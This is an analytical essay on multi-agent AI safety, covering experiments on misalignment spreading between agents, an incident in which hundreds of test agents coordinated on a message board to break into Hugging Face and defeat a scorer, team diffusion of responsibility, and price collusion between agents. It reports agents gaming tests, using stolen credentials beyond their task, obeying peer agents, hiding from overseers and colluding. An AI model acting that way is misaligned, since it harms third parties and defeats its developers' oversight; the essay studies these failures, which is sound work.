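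The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to see insured patients first, but they were pressured to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, every newer model except Qwen3-235B went back to seeing insured patients first. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and changing the order doesn't require selling old holdings. The smaller differences between models are uncertain because the fund task had ten runs per condition and the emergency room had five.

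### More antisocial answers after a game

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in agents' character rather than the adoption of a specific goal. They had three agents play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Each game had five rounds, and in each round the agents chatted briefly and then made a decision. Before and after the game, the agents answered yes/no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

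In some games, all three agents had the same neutral prompt. In others, one agent had the neutral prompt, one had a benevolent prompt, and one had a malicious prompt with instructions to win by any means. The table shows how many percentage points the neutral agent's scores rose or fell after the game.

| Model | Machiavellianism, neutral company | Machiavellianism, mixed company | Agreeableness, neutral company | Agreeableness, mixed company |
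|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | −17 | −32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 | −9 | −15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +4 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Llama and DeepSeek gave more antisocial answers after playing, and the change was larger when one of the players was malicious. Only this additional change can be due to the malicious player, because the rest also appeared among three neutral agents. It accounted for 11 of the 25 points by which DeepSeek's Machiavellianism score rose. Qwen became slightly less Machiavellian in both settings, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed on the two antisocial traits. Chang and colleagues describe a general tendency towards antisocial traits, but their results support this for only two of the four models.

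Even the additional change may have happened because the agent had just been cheated and had learned that trust was a mistake in this game. It could then have answered the questions accordingly without taking on the malicious player's character. An experiment could separate these two explanations by having the malicious player talk ruthlessly but cooperate, or talk kindly but betray the others.

The neutral prompt also described the agent as "a competitive game player", which is itself a role. When the researchers repeated each player's prompt at every turn, the neutral agent's antisocial scores rose further in most cases. This suggests that part of the drift came from the agent playing its own competitive role more fully.

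The experiment bears on only the third of the four tests, by asking questions that went beyond the game. Even there, it measured words rather than actions, and the whole game was still in the agent's context. Chang and colleagues leave open whether such changes go deeper than a strategy for the situation.

### Influence with no visible connection

In all these cases, a person who read the messages could see what was spreading, but this is not always so. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some preference produces seemingly unrelated data, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the preference anyway. A related effect can occur without training, when an apparently unrelated word or number in a prompt makes a model more likely to favour something.

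In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this second effect can spread between agents. They chose three-digit numbers that made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name a particular animal. They then arranged six copies of the model in a chain, with each agent writing to the next, and told the first to be fond of one of these numbers and to spread that fondness. Afterwards, they showed each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal linked to the number.

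Any such conversation can change an agent's answers, so the right baseline is a conversation about random numbers. Compared with that baseline, the first agent in the chain named the lion about 20 times as often on average, and the last agent about twice as often. The effect was still clear in the third agent for nearly all of the ten animals tested, but in the last agent it was statistically reliable for only three. The paper also reports increases of up to 437 times for the last agent, measured against a model that had no conversation at all. Measured against conversations about random numbers, the last agent's largest increase was about seven times.

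The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In chains of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. The average difference in accuracy on questions about common misconceptions was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third, which is about three of the 684 questions. Discussing numbers of either kind lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% without a conversation to between about 71% and 74% after one.

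These agents had no assigned task to abandon, and they could still see the messages when they answered. They passed on a slight preference, which is far from a goal. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaces "viral misalignment" in its subtitle with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the results better. The link between a number and an animal also differs from model to model, so the preference probably wouldn't spread through a chain of different models. The experiment does show that searching agents' messages for a topic can't rule out influence on that topic, but a comparison with random numbers can reveal it.

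## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them to work separately on a security test, but they found each other on a message board they had made. Agents may have adopted each other's methods and goals there, and this is the best-documented case of that kind outside an experiment. OpenAI has published its own account. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

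### From a request for help to an attack

The security test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of text called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

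The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness cannot lead to the flag. Late on 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks realised that a server all the agents used to install software could also carry messages, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

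The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. This would have been enough, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the right weakness, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it.

On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read private data there, and most of the agents on the board turned to the attack. Activity dropped on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

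### Who joined, and why

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part in it. At first only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved, but the share rose rapidly once an agent confirmed that private data could be read. About 200 of the 700 attackers must have come to the board later than those 533, and Wijk and colleagues found that newcomers joined the attack very quickly.

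"Joined" is used broadly here. The count of 700 includes agents that only did supporting work, such as searching for exposed login details, and some of the 533 may have taken part only briefly. The four-hour condition may also leave out agents that looked at the board and moved on. Of all the agents that used the board that week, about 58% joined, although some agents in that larger group had probably stopped before the attack began.

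Wijk and colleagues had an AI system tag the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and one agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
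| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the software that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had a reason for joining that was connected with passing the test. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely, and the list has no category for joining because others had joined, so it can't show how common imitation was.

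Accounts of the main motive also differ. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of such incidents, notes that Hugging Face's own analysis suggested the agents were mainly searching for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues' AI system classed about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent could study a record of another agent's attempt for either purpose.

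### A shared goal or an adopted one

OpenAI names "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns behind the incident. The others are reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and unauthorised communication. Most of the attackers don't clearly fit the definition of goal adoption, because they were already trying to pass a test and another agent supplied the attack as a method for doing so.

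The agents that gave up their own tasks for the group are better evidence. One of them wrote in its reasoning that its task had been a security challenge but that "we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but would give the group information about the scorer. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters for these experiments, and they looked for agents with little of their computing budget left.

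The recruiters could be insistent. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the first agent weighed keeping its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group, and decided to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

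Many of these agents, however, thought they were giving up very little, because they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that had already seen its calculated flag. The recruiters used this as an argument. One agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that invented one type of experiment had more to lose, and it cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its result seemed too high. An agent that drops a task it considers hopeless to help others has changed what it is doing, but it hasn't put the group's goal ahead of one it thinks it could still reach.

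The agents also passed their work on to other agents. As its budget ran down, the board's founder sent its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. The handover let a project outlast the agent that began it, but it is weak evidence that a goal spread, because the successor had the same impossible task and would probably have looked for a way to cheat anyway.

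### Refusals and silence

Some agents read about the attack and declined to take part. One called it "clearly unethical" and added "We won’t". Another agent avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's servers, but kept using the stolen login details. OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account includes a count of refusals, so it is unclear how many of the agents that stayed out had ethical reasons.

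No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it had the authority to settle them.

Agents sometimes used the board to hold each other back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. It asked the others to consent or veto. One vetoed the email, and the first agent dropped the plan. The veto apparently came from the agent that had found the Hugging Face login details, so an agent could take a leading part in the attack and still refuse a particular tactic.

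### Impossible tasks

At least four things could explain why so many agents joined: they faced the same impossible tasks, they had learned to obey other agents, the board attracted agents that were already trying to cheat, or they imitated each other, which is the only one of the four that is contagion in the strict sense.

An agent that keeps trying to pass an impossible test has a reason to cheat regardless of what other agents do. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they could spend more effort on reasoning.

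Such tasks can lead models to break rules without any influence from peers. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, used public models to recreate four steps of the incident in simplified form. In one step, GLM 5.2 had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not reach, and it received no messages from other agents. It tried to get around its network restrictions in all 64 runs and expressed reservations in only two.

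In early July, OpenAI replaced the software server after an outage, which erased an earlier message board. On 8 July, new agents set up two more boards within about five hours, and the founder of the one that became popular did not know about the other. These agents evidently didn't need to see a board to think of one. But the internal model had been trained while agents were already using such boards, so it may have learned the habit then.

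The agents were looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but this doesn't explain why hundreds of agents with different tasks turned to the same company on the same morning.

### Obedience learned in training

OpenAI trains its models to divide work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. OpenAI found that, during one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

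Models trained to work with a coordinator may also obey a stranger on an improvised message board. One agent stopped because its instructions covered only the test software, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and resumed. Agents also respected requests to hold off, though not always. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

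Direct orders can explain only part of the joining, since the tags for assigned work and division of labour applied to only 25 of the 100 agents. Training could have affected more of them by making them more interested in their peers. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, few models asked other agents for help, but the rate rose greatly when the researchers told the model in its prompt that it had been trained to collaborate. In another of their tasks, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents only 2% of the time, while the newer GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often shared methods for breaking in.

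These results come from single agents with simulated peers, and a line in a prompt is only a rough substitute for training. They also concern whether a model contacts others, not whether it obeys them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, so the main evidence on this point is OpenAI's review of its own model. OpenAI considers the link plausible enough that it has begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

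### Imitation

One agent acknowledged that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This is the most direct sign of imitation, but the agent gave two reasons, and it is unclear whether it would have stopped if only one had applied. A model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of why it acted.

The rapid rise from 20% to over 90%, which looks like contagion, began when a working method appeared on the board. The method was useful to an agent whether or not others were using it. The same posts also showed that other agents approved of the attack, so the code and the approval arrived together. Vaid could vary the two separately and found that each made agents more likely to cheat.

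Copying is easier to establish in a much less dramatic case, the use of personal mailboxes. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the number of messages on the board and also came up with mailboxes, apparently without having seen the first one. Several hours after that, a third agent inspected another agent's mailbox, noted that it would use "this new convention", and made its own. Only the third agent referred to another agent's example in its reasoning, so the three mailboxes were probably not a single chain of copying, though the dates alone might suggest one.

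A similar reconstruction for the attack would be harder. Wijk and colleagues matched many messages with the agents that wrote and read them, so researchers could check whether agents that read more about the attack joined sooner. But agents more inclined to attack would also have read more about it, so this correlation would not show that reading led them to join. Vaid's networks of 256 agents had a similar weakness.

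### Agents already looking for a way to cheat

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to influence, because the others' example helped justify what they were already doing. The 1,200 agents on the board were also only a few per cent of those OpenAI launched. Over 90% of this group joined the attack, but given how the group formed, its behaviour is weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same messages.

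This kind of selection can explain why the agents were willing to join the attack, but not why they joined when they did. All 533 had been on the board for hours before the attack began, and most were working on other projects before they switched. Posts on the board must have helped cause the switch, since they supplied the login details and the method that the other agents used. Seeing their peers join in may also have influenced them, but it is unclear how much.

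### What the investigators could not check

The investigation had no comparison group. Wijk and colleagues obtained most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so they could not see how similar agents behaved without it. They could not run that comparison afterwards either, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and did not make it available to them.

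Researchers could still test the explanations on other models. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuild reported incidents offline, along with a control that lacks only the suspected cause. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of control runs. To test the message board this way, researchers could give agents an impossible task and a board that contains a working method of attack, and vary only whether the board shows other agents using it. If agents attacked equally often in both versions, imitation would have had no effect. A version with solvable tasks would measure the effect of impossibility, and randomly choosing which agents see the board would remove the effect of selection.

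The investigators' reliance on AI analysis is another serious limitation. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyze them. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This could make the agents' motives look better than they were, or their teamwork more impressive. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

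The timing of events is also partly an estimate. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators inferred them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but in stretches with few such moments it could be hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show the overall rise in participation, but not always to show which of two agents acted first.

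Missing records are a smaller problem, since the investigators estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the board's activity. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and removed some details, which the investigators considered unimportant to their conclusions except where noted.

### Two readings of the agents' influence

Cotra's (2026) personal essay, *the hugging face attack surprised me*, describes the cooperation as much stronger than expected. Cotra had assumed that a few agents broke out separately to steal answers. Instead, agents pressed each other into sacrifices "in a very human way", often helped their peers when this did not benefit their own tasks, and did not leave the shared work to others. Cotra considers the incident far more severe than any publicly documented before it.

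Anderson is more cautious and writes that "The strength of this spread is not yet clear". Anderson's essay relied on a talk OpenAI gave in early August and could not draw on the two detailed accounts, which were published the same day as the essay. Anderson also asks how much the agents changed each other, whereas Cotra describes what they did for each other.

Anderson's selection argument can't explain the sacrifices, because an agent that only wanted to cheat on its own test would gain nothing by ending its run for others. But the sacrifices don't show that agents learned to help each other from the board. All instances of a model share the same training, and if that training rewarded helping other agents, each would have been ready to help before it found the board. The behavior of newcomers fits this explanation. When one agent discovered the board, it marvelled at the size of the swarm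 and wondered which of the swarm's projects to join, before anyone had tried to recruit it.

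## When copying makes a group worse than its members, and when it is collusion

Developers mostly test a model by itself, but organisations increasingly run many copies of it together. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. One possible reason is that the agents copy each other. Agents can also do worse as a group because none takes charge of a problem, or because they work together against the people they serve.

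### The argument against testing agents one at a time

The experiments on copying support an argument with four premises:

1. Agents shift towards what their peers do.
2. The shift extends to harmful conduct.
3. Agents in real use read what other agents write.
4. Tests of single agents leave the peers out.

If all four are true, an agent can behave well in every test and badly once it joins a group.

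Some agents resist their peers' influence. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments. Future models may resist so well that the argument for testing models with peers no longer applies to them, but a developer can find out whether a new model resists only by running such tests. One good result isn't enough to skip them, since the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 readily copied cheats in Hu and colleagues' study.

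Much of the evidence also concerns harmless choices, such as letters, songs and pizza. A model that follows its peers on these might still refuse to do anything dangerous. However, the agents in Vaid's experiments broke an explicit rule, and Claude Haiku 4.5 spread an instruction to delete a user's files. The evidence therefore supports the premise about harmful conduct well for breaking rules, but less well for actions that a model consistently refuses. The July 2026 incident caused more serious harm, but the investigators could not separate the influence of peers from the effect of the impossible tasks.

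Developers could avoid the problem by keeping agents apart, but many jobs require contact. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with the agents that give them computer access and set up their pay. Agents also find ways to communicate that nobody planned, as they did in July 2026. Anderson describes a similar case from the UK's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

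A more technical objection to the premise about testing is that tests of single agents can include scripted peers, as most of the conformity experiments did. In practice they rarely do. Anderson found in August 2026 that system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, contained almost no tests with several agents. The exceptions were some basic ability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Testers who script peers also have to guess what real peers would write, and this can change as a group works, as the cheating code did in Hu and colleagues' chains.

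The argument shows that the usual tests leave a group's behavior uncertain, but not that groups usually behave worse. In Li and colleagues' debates, for example, more majorities went from wrong to right during discussion than from right to wrong. Finding out whether a group does worse requires giving the same job to a group and to a single agent.

### Teams that ignored or excluded objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 tasks in which a better business result came at an ethical cost. In ten, the agents wrote a consulting proposal, for example on how a bank could raise its profits, and in the other two they wrote software. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business goals than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but lower on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals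 came from teams also rated the teams' proposals lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

The transcripts suggest that dividing up the work caused much of the difference. An agent that had to consider a whole proposal often raised ethical concerns, but one that only had to produce financial projections did not. When an agent objected, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. This is almost the opposite of conformity, because the objectors lost their influence without changing their view.

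Conformity or sycophancy may have played a part in some cases. In one software team, an agent planned to recommend as much misinformation as possible because misinformation attracted readers. A second agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. This is a single example, and the second agent may not have compared the two methods.

The gap between teams and single agents also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a medical task, but stayed at 0.14 on a news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that teams do worse in some realistic cases.

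### Diffusion of responsibility

A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause using five Claude models. In its medical task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

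No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Of the 100 patients used to test the programs, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

Either a single agent wrote the program, or a manager agent divided the job among eight coders running the same model. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of the cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models ranged from 12 to 17. So a model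 that works safely in a team on one task may not do so on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable here because a missed case is fatal according to the task description. In general, this judgment is debatable, since a team that misses more cases also stays closer to the budget.

They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less to prevent a harm than each would do alone. The term comes from psychology research in the 1960s on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. In the medical task, a coder might never run the finished program because its job covered only one part. It might also notice that the program was missing sepsis cases but leave the problem to someone else.

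To test this explanation, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had noticed the harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 18.4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether an agent had tested the program, to 16.8 when the runs were also alike in whether an agent had noticed the harm, and to 3.9 when they were also alike in whether an agent had tried to fix it. Together, the three behaviors account for 84% of the gap, and trying to fix the harm accounts for most of that. Teams apparently scored lower more because they failed to act on the harm than because they failed to notice it.

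This analysis is correlational, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgment. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which some teams' managers named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. These teams scored 26.4 points higher than ordinary teams, and the same three behaviors account for 76% of the improvement. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had to look for safety problems.

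A written statement of the safety requirements raised the score by 15.2 points but hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed the harm. It probably made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Teams with both a safety lead and a written statement did best, scoring 31.8 points higher than ordinary teams. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker on the news task, where the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

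Copying probably didn't cause most of this gap. The coders in the ordinary teams could not message each other, and each had a different part to write. They did share a workspace, so they could have picked up habits from each other's files. Researchers could test this by giving a lone agent the same narrow job and telling it that others will do the rest, without showing it any of their work. If that agent also leaves the harm unfixed, the division of labour is enough to explain the result.

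### When each user has a separate agent

The agents in these teams had a common task, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users but have to share a resource. In all four simulated settings, the groups did worse overall than a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users at once.

In one setting, up to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Groups also spent much of the budget on jobs they didn't finish. Results improved at every group size when an agent with no jobs of its own was added to direct the others, which suggests that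 nobody had been setting priorities for the group.

In another setting, where agents placed a shared food order or made a group booking, the agents influenced each other too little. One user always had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order was sent this request in at least 94% of cases, but the message reached its context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the group had failed to honour the request. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 groups honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed.

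Messaging between agents had mixed effects. In the computing task, groups of Opus 5 agents that could not send messages achieved only 7% of the best result, so messages helped. In a task about scheduling urgent patients at a clinic, Opus 5 groups succeeded in 81% of cases without messages and 70% with them. Messages evidently did some harm there, but the experiment doesn't show whether agents copied bad decisions or merely lost time.

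The comparison also favours the coordinator, a single agent that starts with every user's request in its context. That advantage can't explain all of the gap. When information about the clinic's patients arrived in several calls, Opus 5 groups failed to schedule some urgent patients properly, and in 80% of those cases some agent in the group eventually had all the facts about the patient.

Copying may play a larger part in a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always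 right. Some agents never mentioned what only they knew, which is a failure to communicate. Others mentioned it but did not press the point once the group had formed a view, which looks more like conformity.

### What counts as collusion

In these comparisons, groups did badly without intending to. Agents collude when they act together for their joint advantage, against the interests of those they serve or of third parties. For example, two agents that secretly agree to approve each other's faulty code are colluding against their employer.

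An agent can copy another without colluding. If B copies A's cheat from the shop's log, B may gain from it, but A gains nothing and need not know. Agents can also collude without copying, if they agree on a plan in which each does something different. Whether or not the agents in the July 2026 incident copied each other, they fit the definition of collusion fairly well, because they worked together to defeat a test that their developer had set.

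*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, checks whether some of the agents actually coordinated on a hidden aim, since talk about a secret plan is not enough to show collusion. It also checks how much the coordination harmed their assigned task.

Collusion is also easy to confuse with parallel conduct, in which agents do the same thing independently, as copies of one model often do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Such similarity can be harmful. In another Anthropic experiment, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which only 117 were accepted. This was not collusion, because none of the agents benefited.

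Parallel conduct should become less common if something makes the agents differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this by giving each agent in groups of nine its own random number. A group could complete eight jobs only if at least six requests went to resource A and at least two to resource B. In one comparison, the random numbers hardly changed how often agents chose A overall (158 of 216 choices, against 160), but they improved the mix within groups, and 9 of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs. The numbers contained no information about what the other agents would do, so they helped only by making the agents less alike.

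### Two agents with the same price

Pricing is the hardest case, because agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two online shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $10, and each uses an agent to set its price. Both agents charge $19.99 for weeks.

Two agents that charge the same price may be colluding, but there are at least two other explanations. Both may use the same rule, such as doubling the cost and taking off a cent, or one may copy the other's price. The price level matters too. If both charged $10.01, barely above cost, the equal prices would be a sign of fierce competition, since neither could go lower without giving up nearly all its profit.

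A useful test for collusion is to force one agent to undercut the other and watch the response. The undercutting has to be forced because agents that keep prices high may never do it on their own. A colluding agent will cut its own price for long enough to make the undercutting unprofitable and then try to return to the high price, while an agent that follows a fixed rule will keep its price.

An agent that merely copies prices will also cut its price when a rival does. Its copying can even deter price cuts as punishment would, because undercutting a rival is pointless if the rival matches the new price at once. A second test can separate copying from punishment. The researchers tell the agent that the other shop's price is now fixed, so that shop can't punish a price cut.

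| Reason for the equal prices | Response when the other agent undercuts | Response when the other price can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Same pricing rule | Keeps its price | Keeps its price |
| Copying | Matches the lower price | Keeps matching |
| Collusion | Cuts its price for a while, then raises it again | Undercuts |

The second test would miss an agent that keeps an agreement it could safely break, so messages between the agents are still useful evidence.

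### Anthropic's market experiment

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market, where they all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents had a private channel. One wrote there in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is clearly collusion, because the agreement benefited the agents at their customers' expense.

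In another version, the agents could not send messages but could see each other's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic does not report a forced undercut or how far the prices were above wholesale, so copying or a shared pricing rule could also explain the match.

Incentives are enough to explain the agreement in the first version. Every agent would earn more if all of them kept prices high, so each had a reason to agree even if it had never seen another agent do so. In the version without messages, copying may explain how the agents arrived at exactly the same price, but not why an agent that wanted more profit did not charge a penny less. To hold its price, such an agent would need a reason to expect that undercutting the others would not increase its profit.

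### Why undercutting may not pay

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this question with two agents that competed for 300 rounds and could communicate only through their prices. Their market uses a standard formula for demand. In its simplest version, each item costs 1 to supply, and the number of items that agent A sells at price a when agent B charges b is:

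sales of A = 100 × e^((2 − a)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither. A's profit is its sales multiplied by (a − 1). The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (the competitive price) | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 (the best price for both together) | 34 | 34 |
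| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

At the competitive price, neither agent can gain by changing its price alone. If both charge 1.92, A can raise its profit from 34 to 41 by undercutting B. But if B responds with a price war that brings both down to 1.47, A earns 22 instead of 34 in each round of the war, so even one round loses A more than it gained. An agent that cares about long-run profit and expects this response should keep its price high, so two agents can sustain high prices without copying each other or making an agreement.

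Fish and colleagues ran this market 42 times with GPT-4. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the competitor, but the agents still charged more than the competitive price. Under one version of the instructions, their profits came close to the highest the two could earn together. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents.

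To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in these runs and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices an average of 0.039 higher than it had originally. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also deleted the agent's other notes in both cases, but this can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Concern about a price war was therefore at least part of the reason for the high prices.

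It is less clear whether the agents punished each other. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, an agent lowered its price by only about 1 cent after its competitor had lowered its own by 10 cents. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would have produced the full 10-cent cut. But a 1-cent cut is also a weak punishment. If A cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and B responded this mildly, A would still earn about 40 in the next round. These agents seem to have kept prices high mainly because they expected a price war if they cut them, though their competitor might not have started one. However, the estimate comes from ordinary price changes. Fish and colleagues did not force an agent to make a large, deliberate cut, which might have provoked a stronger reaction.

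They call their result "algorithmic collusion", a term they use for any case in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without humans having designed them to. This definition does not require the agents to act together. The narrower definition used here also requires each agent's restraint to depend on how it expects the other to respond, and the experiment with the replaced plans provides some evidence that it does.

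### The same model with high and low prices

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They studied a harsher market, in which the seller with the lowest price wins all the customers. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they competed with each other. Agents that received only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

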